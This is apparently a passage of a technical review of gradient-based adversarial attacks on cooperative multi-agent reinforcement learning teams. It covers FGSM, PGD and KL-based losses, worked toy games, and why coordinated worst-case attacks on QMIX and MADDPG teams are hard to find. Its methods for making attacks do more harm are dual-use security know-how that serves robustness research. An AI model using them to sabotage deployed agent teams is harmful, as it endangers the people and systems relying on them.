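# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning: why coordinated worst-case behaviour is hard to induce

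## Background: teams trained by reinforcement learning and attacks that follow a gradient

A gradient-based adversarial attack changes a neural network's output by adding a small disturbance to its input. The attacker computes the disturbance from the gradient, a list of derivatives that shows how strongly and in which direction changing each input number moves a chosen quantity. Researchers first built such attacks against image classifiers. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the target is a team of neural networks, each controlling one team member, that have learned by trial and error to collect as much shared reward as they can.

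Gradient attacks on a team often change an agent's action without making the team fail. For example, an agent that would have fired at an enemy steps back instead, and the team still wins. The worst case is the lowest expected team return that any attacker with the same means could cause, and it can be well below the return that a gradient attack produces. The reasons for this gap lie in what a team optimises, how it learns, and what a gradient attack computes.

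### The team and its shared reward

The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) write it as a tuple ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩ in *QMIX*. At each time step the environment is in a state s from the set S, which none of the n agents sees in full. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ from the set Z, produced from the state by the observation function O, and picks an action uᵢ from the set U. The actions of all agents form the joint action u = (u₁, …, uₙ). The transition function P gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function r(s, u) returns a single number that all agents share as their reward.

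The team return from time t onwards adds up these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The joint action-value Q(s, u) is the expected return if the team takes joint action u in state s and then follows its policies, the rules that turn what each agent has observed into an action. Q is the natural measure of how much return the team loses by taking a wrong action, but it is hard to learn because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions at every step.

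Each agent bases its action on its whole history of observations and actions, τᵢ, because a single observation shows only part of the state. In practice, the agent uses a network with memory, so a disturbance to one observation can stay in the memory and affect later actions even after the attacker has stopped.

### Training together, acting apart

Most methods for training such teams use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training happens in a simulator or laboratory, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history. Once deployed, each agent can use only its own history. QMIX and MADDPG are two such methods, and many attacks on teams target one or the other.

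In QMIX, each agent has its own network, which takes in the current observation and the agent's last action and puts out a value Qᵢ for every available action. A second network, the mixing network, combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into a single estimate of the team return, Qₜₒₜ. Rashid and colleagues impose one constraint on it:

∂Qₜₒₜ / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's. If every agent takes the action with its own highest Qᵢ, the joint action therefore has the highest Qₜₒₜ, and there is no need to search through billions of combinations. QMIX enforces the constraint by keeping the weights of the mixing network non-negative. Other small networks generate those weights from the full state, so a change in the state can still raise or lower Qₜₒₜ. Training reduces the squared difference between Qₜₒₜ and a target, which is the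 reward just received plus γ times the highest Qₜₒₜ at the next step. Because of the constraint, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

The agents may also share one set of weights, with each agent's identity number added to its observation. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this option as a way to speed up learning. An attacker who obtains one agent's network in such a team also has the networks of all the other agents.

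QMIX handles discrete actions. For continuous ones, such as the torque on a robot's joint, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proposed MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. Each agent has two networks. The actor μᵢ, with weights θᵢ, turns the agent's observation into an action. The centralised critic Qᵢ takes the actions of all agents together with state information x, and estimates the return. The actor learns by following

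∂J/∂θᵢ = E[ ∂μᵢ(oᵢ)/∂θᵢ · ∂Qᵢ(x, u₁, …, uₙ)/∂uᵢ ], evaluated at uᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

where J is the expected return and E an average over recorded experience. The second factor is the direction in which agent i's action should move to raise the estimated return, and the first converts that direction into a change of weights. Lowe and colleagues gave every agent its own critic so that the method would also cover agents with conflicting rewards. In a purely cooperative team one shared critic will do, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out. The same text adds that few people still use MADDPG itself, while the centralised critic has spread widely.

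The MADDPG update moves one agent's action while treating the others' as fixed. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-agent game to show why this is a weakness. The reward rises along a narrow diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the agents receive a small penalty everywhere off the path. At the starting point, neither agent can gain by moving alone, so each agent's gradient is zero, and MADDPG got stuck there. Taking the gradient over both actions jointly gave a direction up the path, and with only that change MADDPG reached the optimum. An attacker who computes each agent's disturbance separately can get stuck in the same way when trying to lower the reward.

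The mixing network and the critics are used during training, but only the agent networks run in deployment. Someone who copies a deployed team therefore gets the functions from observation to action, and may well get no estimate of the team return.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers. Let x be the input, y its correct label, θ the weights of the network and L the loss, a number that is large when the network gets the label wrong. One step produces the perturbed input

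x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack changes each feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The budget ε limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the method's success to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If a linear function has n features and weights of average size m, moving every feature by ε in the right direction shifts the output by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of features, and an image can have thousands of pixels. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong when they were perturbed with ε = 0.25.

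FGSM needs a correct label y, which an agent does not have. Huang, Papernot and colleagues brought FGSM to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). They assumed that the trained policy already plays well and used its preferred action as y, so the loss rises as that action becomes less probable. For agents that always pick the action with the highest Q-value, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Huang and colleagues turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax (each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its Q-value). They used these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still picked the action with the highest Q-value.

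A small invented example shows the whole calculation. An agent in a battle game receives two features, its own health x₁ = 0.5 and the enemy's health x₂ = 0.9, and values its two actions as follows:

Q(attack) = 1 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ = 0.7

Q(retreat) = 1 + x₁ − x₂ = 0.6

It attacks. The softmax gives attacking a probability of 0.525 and retreating 0.475, and the loss is −ln 0.525, or about 0.64. The derivative of this loss with respect to each feature is −0.475 times the difference between the two actions' weights on that feature:

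∂L/∂x₁ = −0.475 × (3 − 1) = −0.95

∂L/∂x₂ = −0.475 × (−2 + 1) = +0.475

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. With ε = 0.05, the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second, so the agent receives (0.45, 0.95) instead of (0.5, 0.9), although the real health of the two units has not changed. The agent's values become 0.45 for attacking and 0.50 for retreating, so it retreats.

The lead of attacking over retreating is 2x₁ − x₂, and the step cuts it by 3ε, so any budget above about 0.033 flips the choice. A budget of 0.02 shrinks the lead from 0.1 to 0.04, and the agent still attacks. Of the four ways to move both features by 0.05, only the FGSM step makes the agent retreat. With two actions and linear values, FGSM finds the best perturbation within the budget, which agrees with the observation by Goodfellow and colleagues that the method is exact for logistic regression. But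 the calculation doesn't include the team's reward, so the loss would have risen just as much if retreating had been a good move.

The example computes an untargeted attack, which pushes the agent off its original action without specifying a replacement. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the replacement beforehand, substitutes it for y, and steps against the gradient, with a minus sign in front of ε, to make that action more probable. The two attacks are equivalent when the agent has only two actions, but when it has ten, an untargeted step may lead to any of the other nine.

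### Many steps

Real networks bend, and a direction that raises the loss at x may stop doing so halfway to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any feature outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as the one-step version of this search. They tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points but reached almost the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD, though isolated higher maxima might exist.

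The evidence for PGD is good, but it concerns how well PGD maximises a given loss on image classifiers. Raising a classifier's loss is nearly the same as harming it, because the attacker wants a wrong label. For an agent acting over many steps, a higher loss can fail to cause harm, so PGD may maximise the loss almost perfectly without changing the team's return.

### From Atari to teams

The first results on single agents showed little sign of this difficulty. Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three different algorithms on four Atari video games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. In Pong, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017)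 found that FGSM was orders of magnitude more effective than random noise, and that an attacker could save effort by using the agent's value estimates to choose when to attack.

Pong is easy to attack, though, because a missed ball loses a point and there is no teammate to cover the mistake. The attacker also has a large input to perturb, since Huang and colleagues fed their agents four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

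Attacks on cooperative teams came three years later. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first study of such attacks. They attacked a QMIX team in the strategy game StarCraft II by perturbing the observation of one agent, chosen in advance. That observation had 96 features, so by the linear argument above, the same ε and average weight would shift the output about 300 times less than with the Atari images. Lin and colleagues list this low dimension among the reasons they could not simply reuse the attacks on single agents.

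### Who changes what, and with what knowledge

In a common setting for attacks on teams, training is over and the weights are frozen, so the team cannot learn to counter the attack. At run time the attacker adds a perturbation within the budget ε to what one or more agents observe, and those agents act on the altered observations. The environment's rules stay the same, so the attack can cause damage only through the actions those agents choose.

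A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights of the victims' networks and can compute ∇ₓL directly. A black-box attacker has neither, so it usually builds a substitute policy, computes perturbations on it, and relies on the fact that inputs which fool one network often fool another trained for the same task. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that training a substitute from scratch requires access to the training environment, while imitating the victims requires a record of their observations and actions. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations were weaker when they came from a policy with a different random initialisation, and even weaker when the training algorithm also differed, though they still did considerable harm in most games.

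Attackers can also target messages, actions or the training process. A message attack alters what agents tell one another. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) distinguishes broadcast attacks, which change a message for everyone, from single-victim attacks, which change only what one agent receives. The same gradient methods apply almost unchanged, because a received message is part of the agent's input. An action attack replaces the agent's action directly, so it doesn't depend on first perturbing the network's input successfully. Training-time attacks, or poisoning, corrupt the rewards, observations or actions from which the team learns. Unlike run-time attacks, they shape the policy before it is deployed. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a method by Wu and colleagues that poisons the rewards of cooperative teams learning from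 stored data.

### The test environments

Much of the experimental work on these teams uses three families of simulated tasks. One is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues built on StarCraft II and described in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's scripted opponent, observes only what lies within its sight range, and chooses among 7 to 70 discrete actions, depending on the scenario. The default reward counts damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory, but the main measure is the share of battles won. Scenario names list the units. In 2s3z, for example, two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical army.

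The particle environments, which Lowe and colleagues used to test MADDPG, are simpler. The agents are discs that move on a plane with a few landmarks. In cooperative navigation, they must cover all the landmarks without colliding, and in predator-prey, several slow agents chase a faster one. Multi-agent MuJoCo, from Peng and colleagues, divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. For example, two agents might each control three joints of a running "half-cheetah", or six agents might control one joint each.

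The effect of a small perturbation depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. A SMAC agent picks the action with the highest value, so a perturbation that doesn't change which action ranks highest has no effect at that step, as with the budget of 0.02 in the worked example. The joints of a MuJoCo robot take continuous commands, so almost any perturbation changes the action slightly, and the attacker has to make many small errors add up to a fall.

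## What the worst case for a team is

An attacker who wants to bring a frozen team down to its worst case, W, has to solve a minimisation problem. If δᵢ,ₜ is the perturbation of victim i's observation at time step t, the problem is:

W = min E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with ‖δᵢ,ₜ‖∞ ≤ ε for every victim i and every time step t

The minimum runs over all victims and all time steps, so a perturbation may do no harm at first but set up damage twenty steps later. The attacker can also react to events during the episode, so the solution is a rule that gives the perturbation for each victim in each situation. E averages over randomness in the environment and in the agents' choices, so W is the lowest average return, and a single episode can end lower. *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Liu et al., 2023) uses much the same objective for a Dec-POMDP in which M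 of the N agents are victims.

W depends on what the attacker can do as well as on the team. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested teams against an attacker that perturbs all agents with a budget of 0.1 and one that perturbs a single agent with a budget of 0.2. Each attacker can do things the other can't, so a team may withstand one and fail against the other. For example, Li and colleagues found that policies robust to action noise on all agents may fail under observation noise on a single agent.

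Li and colleagues also define robustness as the expected return averaged over a distribution of perturbations. A team can do well on that average and still have a very low W if only a few of the possible perturbations are harmful, because an attacker looks for those few.

### Changing an action, lowering a value, lowering the return

An attacker can aim to change a victim's action, lower the joint action-value Q(s, u) at the current step, or lower the return of the whole episode. These aims are easy to confuse, but only the return appears in W.

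An invented example separates them. A team of delivery robots will earn 10 if nobody interferes, and an attacker can push one robot into any of three other actions:

- The robot passes a pillar on the left instead of the right, and the team still earns 10.
- The robot drops its parcel, which ends the episode with a return of 7.
- The robot drives onto a narrow bridge. Without further interference the team earns 9, since the detour costs a little time, but one more perturbation on the bridge sends the robot over the edge and the team earns 0.

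An attacker who only wants to change the action can choose the pillar. One who wants the lowest Q chooses the dropped parcel, because Q doesn't account for further attacks and is therefore 9 for the bridge. An attacker who wants to minimise the return chooses the bridge.

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, present an attack that perturbs both the victims' observations and the actions they carry out. They consider the best attack over a whole episode intractable and instead lower the critic's value one step at a time. They acknowledge that this is myopic, since an optimal attacker might give up a large immediate drop in value to lure the agents into a "trap state". They also state that the gap between their attack and the optimal one is bounded if the critic's error is bounded, but a bounded gap can still be wide. In the robot example, the one-step attacker has exact values for all the actions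 and still leaves the team with 7 points that an optimal attacker would take.

There is a mathematical link between changed actions and lost return, but it runs in one direction. For a single agent, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, prove that

largest loss of value ≤ α · D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · Rₘₐₓ

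Here Rₘₐₓ is the largest absolute reward in a single step, and D is the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without a permitted perturbation. This distance runs from 0, when the probabilities stay the same, to 1, when they no longer overlap. The inequality only limits the loss from above, so the attacker can do little harm if D is tiny but can't necessarily do much harm if D is large.

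The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once D exceeds about 0.005. For agents that always take the highest-valued action, as in QMIX, Guo and colleagues note that the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The bound then guarantees only that an attack which changes no action does no harm. *SAJA* extends the bound to teams and treats it as support for making the agents' actions differ as much as possible, which is more than an upper bound can justify.

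### The attacker's own decision problem

In the same work, Zhang and colleagues give a way to compute W exactly, at least in small cases. They define a state-adversarial Markov decision process for one agent. In state s, the adversary shows the agent another state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all states within sensor error of s. The agent acts on ŝ, but the environment transitions from the true state s.

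Once the agent's policy π is frozen, the agent is just another part of the attacker's environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the same states as before. Its available actions in state s are the members of B(s), and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Showing ŝ leads to the next state s′ with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

This is the chance that the agent picks action a after seeing ŝ, times the chance that a leads from the true state to s′, summed over the actions. Ordinary decision processes with finitely many states and actions always have an optimal policy, and there is always one that depends only on the current state and makes no random choices. So an optimal attacker exists too, and it doesn't need to randomise. The values Ṽ that the agent gets against it satisfy

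Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

This equation has Ṽ on both sides, so each value already includes the damage from later attacks. In the robot example, Ṽ for the bridge is 0, although Q is 9. Zhang and colleagues solve the equation iteratively. They start with Ṽ = 0 everywhere, try every permitted ŝ in each state, keep the lowest result, and repeat until the values stop changing. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the procedure always converges.

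Their example has three states, two actions and a discount factor γ of 0.99. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking action 2 in the first state or action 1 in either of the other two. Without an attacker, the best policy earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary shows the agent the second state whenever it is in the first, and the first whenever it is in either of the others. An agent following that policy then takes the wrong action at every step, and its value falls to 0. An agent that chooses each action with probability 1/2 has a value of 50 with or without the attack, because its choice doesn't depend on what it sees.

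A StarCraft battle has too many states to check this way, let alone every permitted perturbation in each state. Reinforcement learning can search for an approximate solution instead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) does this for a single agent. For a QMIX team, Guo and colleagues train the attackers as a second team, whose actions are perturbations and whose reward is the negative of the victims' reward. A learned attacker may miss the best attack, so the team's return against it is only an upper bound on W.

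### What several agents add

Two agents can receive different false observations of the state at the same step. The single-agent model cannot represent this, because it has only one observation to perturb. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su et al., 2022) therefore defines a state-adversarial Markov game, in which each agent i has its own adversary and its own set Pᵢ(s) of permitted perturbations. The permitted joint perturbations are the product P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s), so any permitted perturbation of one agent can be combined with any permitted perturbation of another. Each set includes the true state, so an adversary may leave its agent's observation unchanged.

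The single-agent argument still works against a frozen team. Han and colleagues treat all the adversaries as one decision-maker whose action is a list of perturbed states, one per agent, and whose reward is the negative of the team's. With finitely many states and actions, this decision process has an optimal policy, so there is an optimal joint attack against any fixed team policy. The attack need not randomise, so each adversary's part can be a fixed function of the true state. If every adversary sees the true state, they can agree on their parts beforehand and needn't communicate during the episode.

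Han and colleagues also prove that some things do not always exist, but these results concern the team's best defence. They use a game with two states, s₁ and s₂, in which two agents choose between actions a₁ and a₂. In s₁ the agents earn 1 if they pick the same action, and in s₂ they earn 1 if they pick different ones. The adversaries may show either state to either agent, and γ is again 0.99. Three team policies fare as follows:

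| Team policy | Value without attack | Value under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in s₁, different actions in s₂ | 100 from either state | 0 from either state |
| Always different actions | 0 from s₁, 100 from s₂ | 0 from s₁, 100 from s₂ |
| Each agent tosses a coin | 50 from either state | 50 from either state |

A team policy that was best from every starting state would have to earn 100 from s₂ under attack. To do that, its agents would have to pick different actions in s₂ even when the adversaries show them s₁. But they would then also pick different actions when they really are in s₁, and earn nothing there. So no policy is best from both states. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a single agent.

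Han and colleagues change one transition of the game and show that the resulting game has no robust Nash equilibrium covering all states. In such an equilibrium, no agent and no adversary could gain by changing its policy alone, whatever the starting state. A game with finitely many states and actions still always has a policy that maximises the worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states. For example, if the game always starts in s₂, the policy of always picking different actions achieves the maximum, which is 100.

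None of this puts the worst case of a frozen team in doubt. The model simplifies the agents by assuming that they see a perturbed version of the full state and have no memory. If the team members have memory, as real ones do, the attacker's problem is still an ordinary decision process as long as its state also includes the contents of those memories, but it is much larger. It is harder still for an attacker who cannot observe this whole state.

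Han and colleagues also trained adversary networks in the particle environments. In cooperative navigation, MADDPG agents had a mean episode reward of −389 without perturbations, −488 with random perturbations and −538 with the trained adversaries. Those adversaries learned against the robust agents that Han and colleagues propose, so they may not be optimal against MADDPG agents. The worst case for MADDPG agents may be lower than −538.

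### The joint actions an attacker can reach

The product structure carries over from perturbations to actions. For an agent that always picks its highest-valued action, let Aᵢ be the set of actions that the attacker can make agent i take at the current step:

Aᵢ = { the action agent i picks on seeing oᵢ + δ, for any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The agents have separate policies, so perturbing agent 1's observation doesn't change what agent 2 does at that step. Each agent also has its own perturbation budget, so perturbing agent 1 doesn't limit how much the attacker can perturb agent 2. The reachable joint actions are therefore A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ, where Aᵢ is the set of actions the attacker can make agent i take. If one perturbation makes agent 1 retreat and another makes agent 2 fire at the wrong enemy, the attacker can cause both at once.

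Coordinating the victims thus needs no extra budget. The attacker has to choose the right action from each agent's reachable set, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 5 reachable actions for each of 10 agents, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. Even with 2 per agent, there are 1,024. With the equation for Ṽ, the attacker doesn't have to list whole sequences of steps, but still has to minimise over all these combinations in every state.

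If the team's return were a sum of separate contributions from each agent, the attacker could find each agent's worst action separately, with 5 × 10 = 50 evaluations. In a cooperative task, though, the harm from one agent's error usually depends on what the others do.

The reachable set is no longer a full product if the victims share a limit. If the attacker may perturb up to 2 of the 10 agents at a given step, the reachable joint actions are the original one, 10 × 4 = 40 with one changed action, and 45 × 16 = 720 with two, for a total of 761. A perturbed broadcast message links the victims too, because the same change enters several agents' inputs. The product also describes only one step. Agent 1's current action affects what agent 2 observes next, and therefore which actions the attacker can make agent 2 take.

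### Two attacks that cancel each other

A constructed game shows how a gradient can lead to the wrong combination of actions. Two agents each choose left or right, and the team earns 10 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Both currently choose left. Switching either agent alone to right reduces the team's reward to 0, but switching both leaves it at 10 because they again choose the same side.

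Let p be the probability that the first agent chooses right and q the probability that the second does, and suppose the budget is large enough to move each anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected return is

J(p, q) = 10[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 10(1 − p − q + 2pq)

with derivatives

∂J/∂p = 10(2q − 1) and ∂J/∂q = 10(2p − 1)

At the starting point (0, 0), both derivatives are −10, so an attacker who wants to lower J raises both p and q. These derivatives are the exact gradient of the true return with respect to both agents, yet a full step that raises both ends at (1, 1), where the return is 10 again. A linear forecast from the gradient predicts a return of 10 − 10 − 10 = −10, which is impossible in this game. The forecast omits the term 20pq, which is zero at the start and adds 20 when both agents flip.

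Smaller steps avoid the overshoot, but the search then stops at a saddle point. Since p and q start equal and have equal derivatives, they stay equal. Along the line p = q, the return is 5 + 20(p − ½)², which falls from 10 to 5 at (½, ½), where both derivatives are zero. From there, the return rises if p and q move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. The minimum of 0 lies at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where exactly one agent has flipped.

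A return of 5 is a partial success for the attacker only if the agents actually choose at random. If the attacker uses the softmax probabilities p and q only to compute gradients, and each agent takes its more probable action, then both still choose left for any p = q below ½ and the team keeps its full 10 points.

The stall at the saddle depends on perfect symmetry between the agents, which a random starting point breaks. The table shows two runs of gradient descent with steps of 0.01 times the gradient and with p and q kept between 0 and 1. In one run p and q start equal, and in the other p starts 0.01 ahead of q.

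| Steps taken | Return from (0, 0) | Return from (0.01, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 5.06 | 5.04 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 4.27 |
| 26 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The difference between p and q grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, so the second run eventually reaches the minimum. But after ten steps the two runs are still almost indistinguishable, and an attacker who stopped there would miss the worst case.

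PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which can also cancel the benefit of a random start. From (0.02, 0.05), steps of 0.1 lead to (0.42, 0.45) and then (0.52, 0.55), where both signs reverse. The search then alternates between these two points indefinitely, with returns just above 5. Steps of 0.01 are smaller than the gap between p and q, so with them the search reaches (0, 1).

Updating the agents in turn works faster. With q at 0, the attacker moves p to 1 and then recomputes the gradient for the second agent. The derivative ∂J/∂q is now +10, so the attacker leaves q at 0 and the team earns nothing. Differences between the agents' networks or observations can also break the symmetry. Agents with shared weights and similar observations are closer to the symmetric case.

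The game also has two optimal attacks, one for each agent that might flip, and both produce the same lowest return. The optimal joint perturbation is therefore not unique, contrary to a claim that Guo and colleagues repeat from an earlier paper. If each victim's attacker independently picks one of the two attacks, the attackers may flip both agents or neither, and in either case the team loses nothing.

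Attacking the agents in turn does not always work, though. Suppose the team has a backup, so that it earns 10 unless both agents choose right. The return is then 10(1 − pq), and both derivatives are zero at (0, 0). Neither the joint gradient nor an attack on one agent at a time leaves this point, although switching both agents to right would reduce the return from 10 to 0. At (0.01, 0.01) the gradient is no longer zero, and a search that starts there with the step size used in the table reaches (1, 1) in about fifty steps.

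## Changing an action is not the same as harming the team

In the game where two attacks cancelled each other, the attacker could at least follow the gradient of the true return. A standard gradient attack on a team follows a loss that is computed from one agent's outputs and does not include the reward.

### What the two standard losses measure

The untargeted loss is the cross-entropy from the FGSM example, with the agent's own preferred action a* as the label. For an agent that outputs Q-values it is

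L_u = −log p(a*), where p(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ_b e^Q(b)

Only the probability of a* enters the formula. The loss is therefore the same whether the rest of the probability goes to a harmless action or a disastrous one. Its gradient with respect to the observation o shows where the probability tends to go:

∇ₒL_u = Σ_{b ≠ a*} p(b) · [∇ₒQ(b) − ∇ₒQ(a*)]

In the gradient used to compute the perturbation, each alternative action b has a weight equal to its current probability. Suppose an agent in a battle game values attacking at 2.0, retreating at 1.8 and standing still under fire at 0. The softmax gives these actions probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, so retreating has six times the weight of standing still. If the Q-values are right, the gradient pushes the agent most strongly towards the mistake that does the least harm.

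Zhang and colleagues proposed another loss for single agents, in an attack they call Maximal Action Difference (MAD). It looks for the permitted observation ŝ at which the agent's policy differs most from its policy in the true state s, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL = Σₐ π(a | s) · log[ π(a | s) / π(a | ŝ) ]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the actions that the agent favoured in s become less probable in ŝ. If the agent puts all its probability on a* in s, the sum reduces to −log π(a* | ŝ), which is the untargeted loss.

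When actions are continuous and the policy adds the same amount of random noise to every joint of a robot, MAD maximises the squared distance between the average action with and without the perturbation. It therefore scores a 0.3 change in one joint's torque higher than a 0.2 change in another's, even if the second joint is the one that keeps the robot upright. At the true observation, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and a single FGSM step leaves the observation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a search that adds random noise to the gradient steps.

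### Why a changed action may cost nothing

Many tasks have several good solutions. For example, a unit in a battle can often shoot at either of two enemies. A well-trained agent gives such actions similar Q-values, which makes them the easiest for an attack to swap.

Teammates can also make up for an error. Suppose five agents fire at an enemy that dies after three hits. An attacker who makes two of them miss has changed 40% of the team's actions, but the enemy survives only if a third agent also misses. Andam and colleagues found that their black-box attack, Misalign, stayed strong as long as it targeted at least half of the agents. This is some indirect evidence that unattacked teammates limit the damage, though attacking fewer agents also causes fewer errors in the first place.

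An agent may also correct its own mistake. If a perturbation pushes it one square off its route, it can step back on its next move, and the team loses only a little time. These reasons may all have contributed to plain FGSM's poor results against a QMIX team in StarCraft.

### Does a large action difference imply large damage?

The case for MAD rests on the upper bound α · D that Zhang and colleagues place on the loss of value, and an upper bound can't show that a large change of policy is harmful. Their proof shows where the information about harm drops out. One step deals with the sum

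Σₐ [π(a | s) − π(a | ŝ)] · r(a)

where r(a) is the expected immediate reward of action a. Zhang and colleagues replace each difference and each reward with its absolute value, which can only make the sum larger. Suppose a perturbation moves the agent from an action that earns 1 to another that also earns 1. The original sum is 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be, but with absolute values it is 2. After this step the bound no longer distinguishes a harmful change from a harmless one.

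The theorem also implies that a loss of value ℓ requires a distance D of at least ℓ/α. With α at 19,802, as in the earlier calculation, that minimum is only about 0.0025 for a loss of 50 out of a possible 100. An attacker therefore needs some action difference, but the theorem gives no reason to seek the largest one.

The bound is more useful for defence. Zhang and colleagues penalised action differences during training, which made their agents much harder to attack. In the simulated robot task Hopper, the lowest average reward under any of their attacks rose from 734 to between 1,224 and 1,403, depending on how they computed the penalty.

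An attack that maximises the sum of the agents' KL divergences, as Guo and colleagues recommend in *SAJA*, can harm the team less than one with a smaller sum. In the earlier game, where two agents earn 10 for choosing the same side, the expected return is 9.8 if each chooses left with probability 0.99. Changing one agent's probability to 0.01 gives a sum of 4.5 and cuts the expected return to 0.2. Changing both agents' probabilities to 0.01 doubles the sum to 9.0 but leaves the expected return at 9.8.

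Pushing an agent as far as possible still has some theoretical support. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) treat an attack on a single agent's observations as a change from one policy to another. They prove that the set of policies the attacker can reach has one that is optimal for the attacker on its outermost boundary, where no reachable policy lies further out in the same direction. In a single state, this is because the value rises throughout, falls throughout or stays the same as the action probabilities shift along a straight line, so a harmful shift is most harmful at its end. But the theorem does not identify the harmful direction. Sun and colleagues also prove that common heuristic attacks can miss the strongest adversary, and their method uses reinforcement learning to find the direction.

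Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how much the direction can matter. The table gives average episode rewards of single agents in three simulated robot tasks. The last column shows results for an attack that pushes the agent towards actions with a low estimated value.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Value-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
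| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

In Humanoid, MAD did nearly as much damage as the value-based attack, so large action differences can be very harmful. In Walker2d, MAD did no more damage than random noise, while the value-based attack cut the agent's reward by 80% with the same budget. Tested only with MAD, the Walker2d agent would have seemed robust.

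### Losses that take harm into account

Standen and colleagues tried to include harm to the team in the loss without training a separate attacker. Their attacks perturb only the messages that a single victim receives from other agents at a given step. They distinguish attack success, which means that the victim's action changes, from attack impact, which is the effect of that change on the team's performance.

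The attacker has white-box access, and the victims are agents trained by Q-learning. Standen and colleagues assume that these agents are well trained, so that the Q-values accurately predict the return of each action. The harm of an action a is then the amount by which its value falls short of the best:

Q_diff(a) = max Q − Q(a)

The maximum loss concentrates on the action a_w that looked worst before the attack, meaning the one with the largest Q_diff:

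L_m = log p(a_w)

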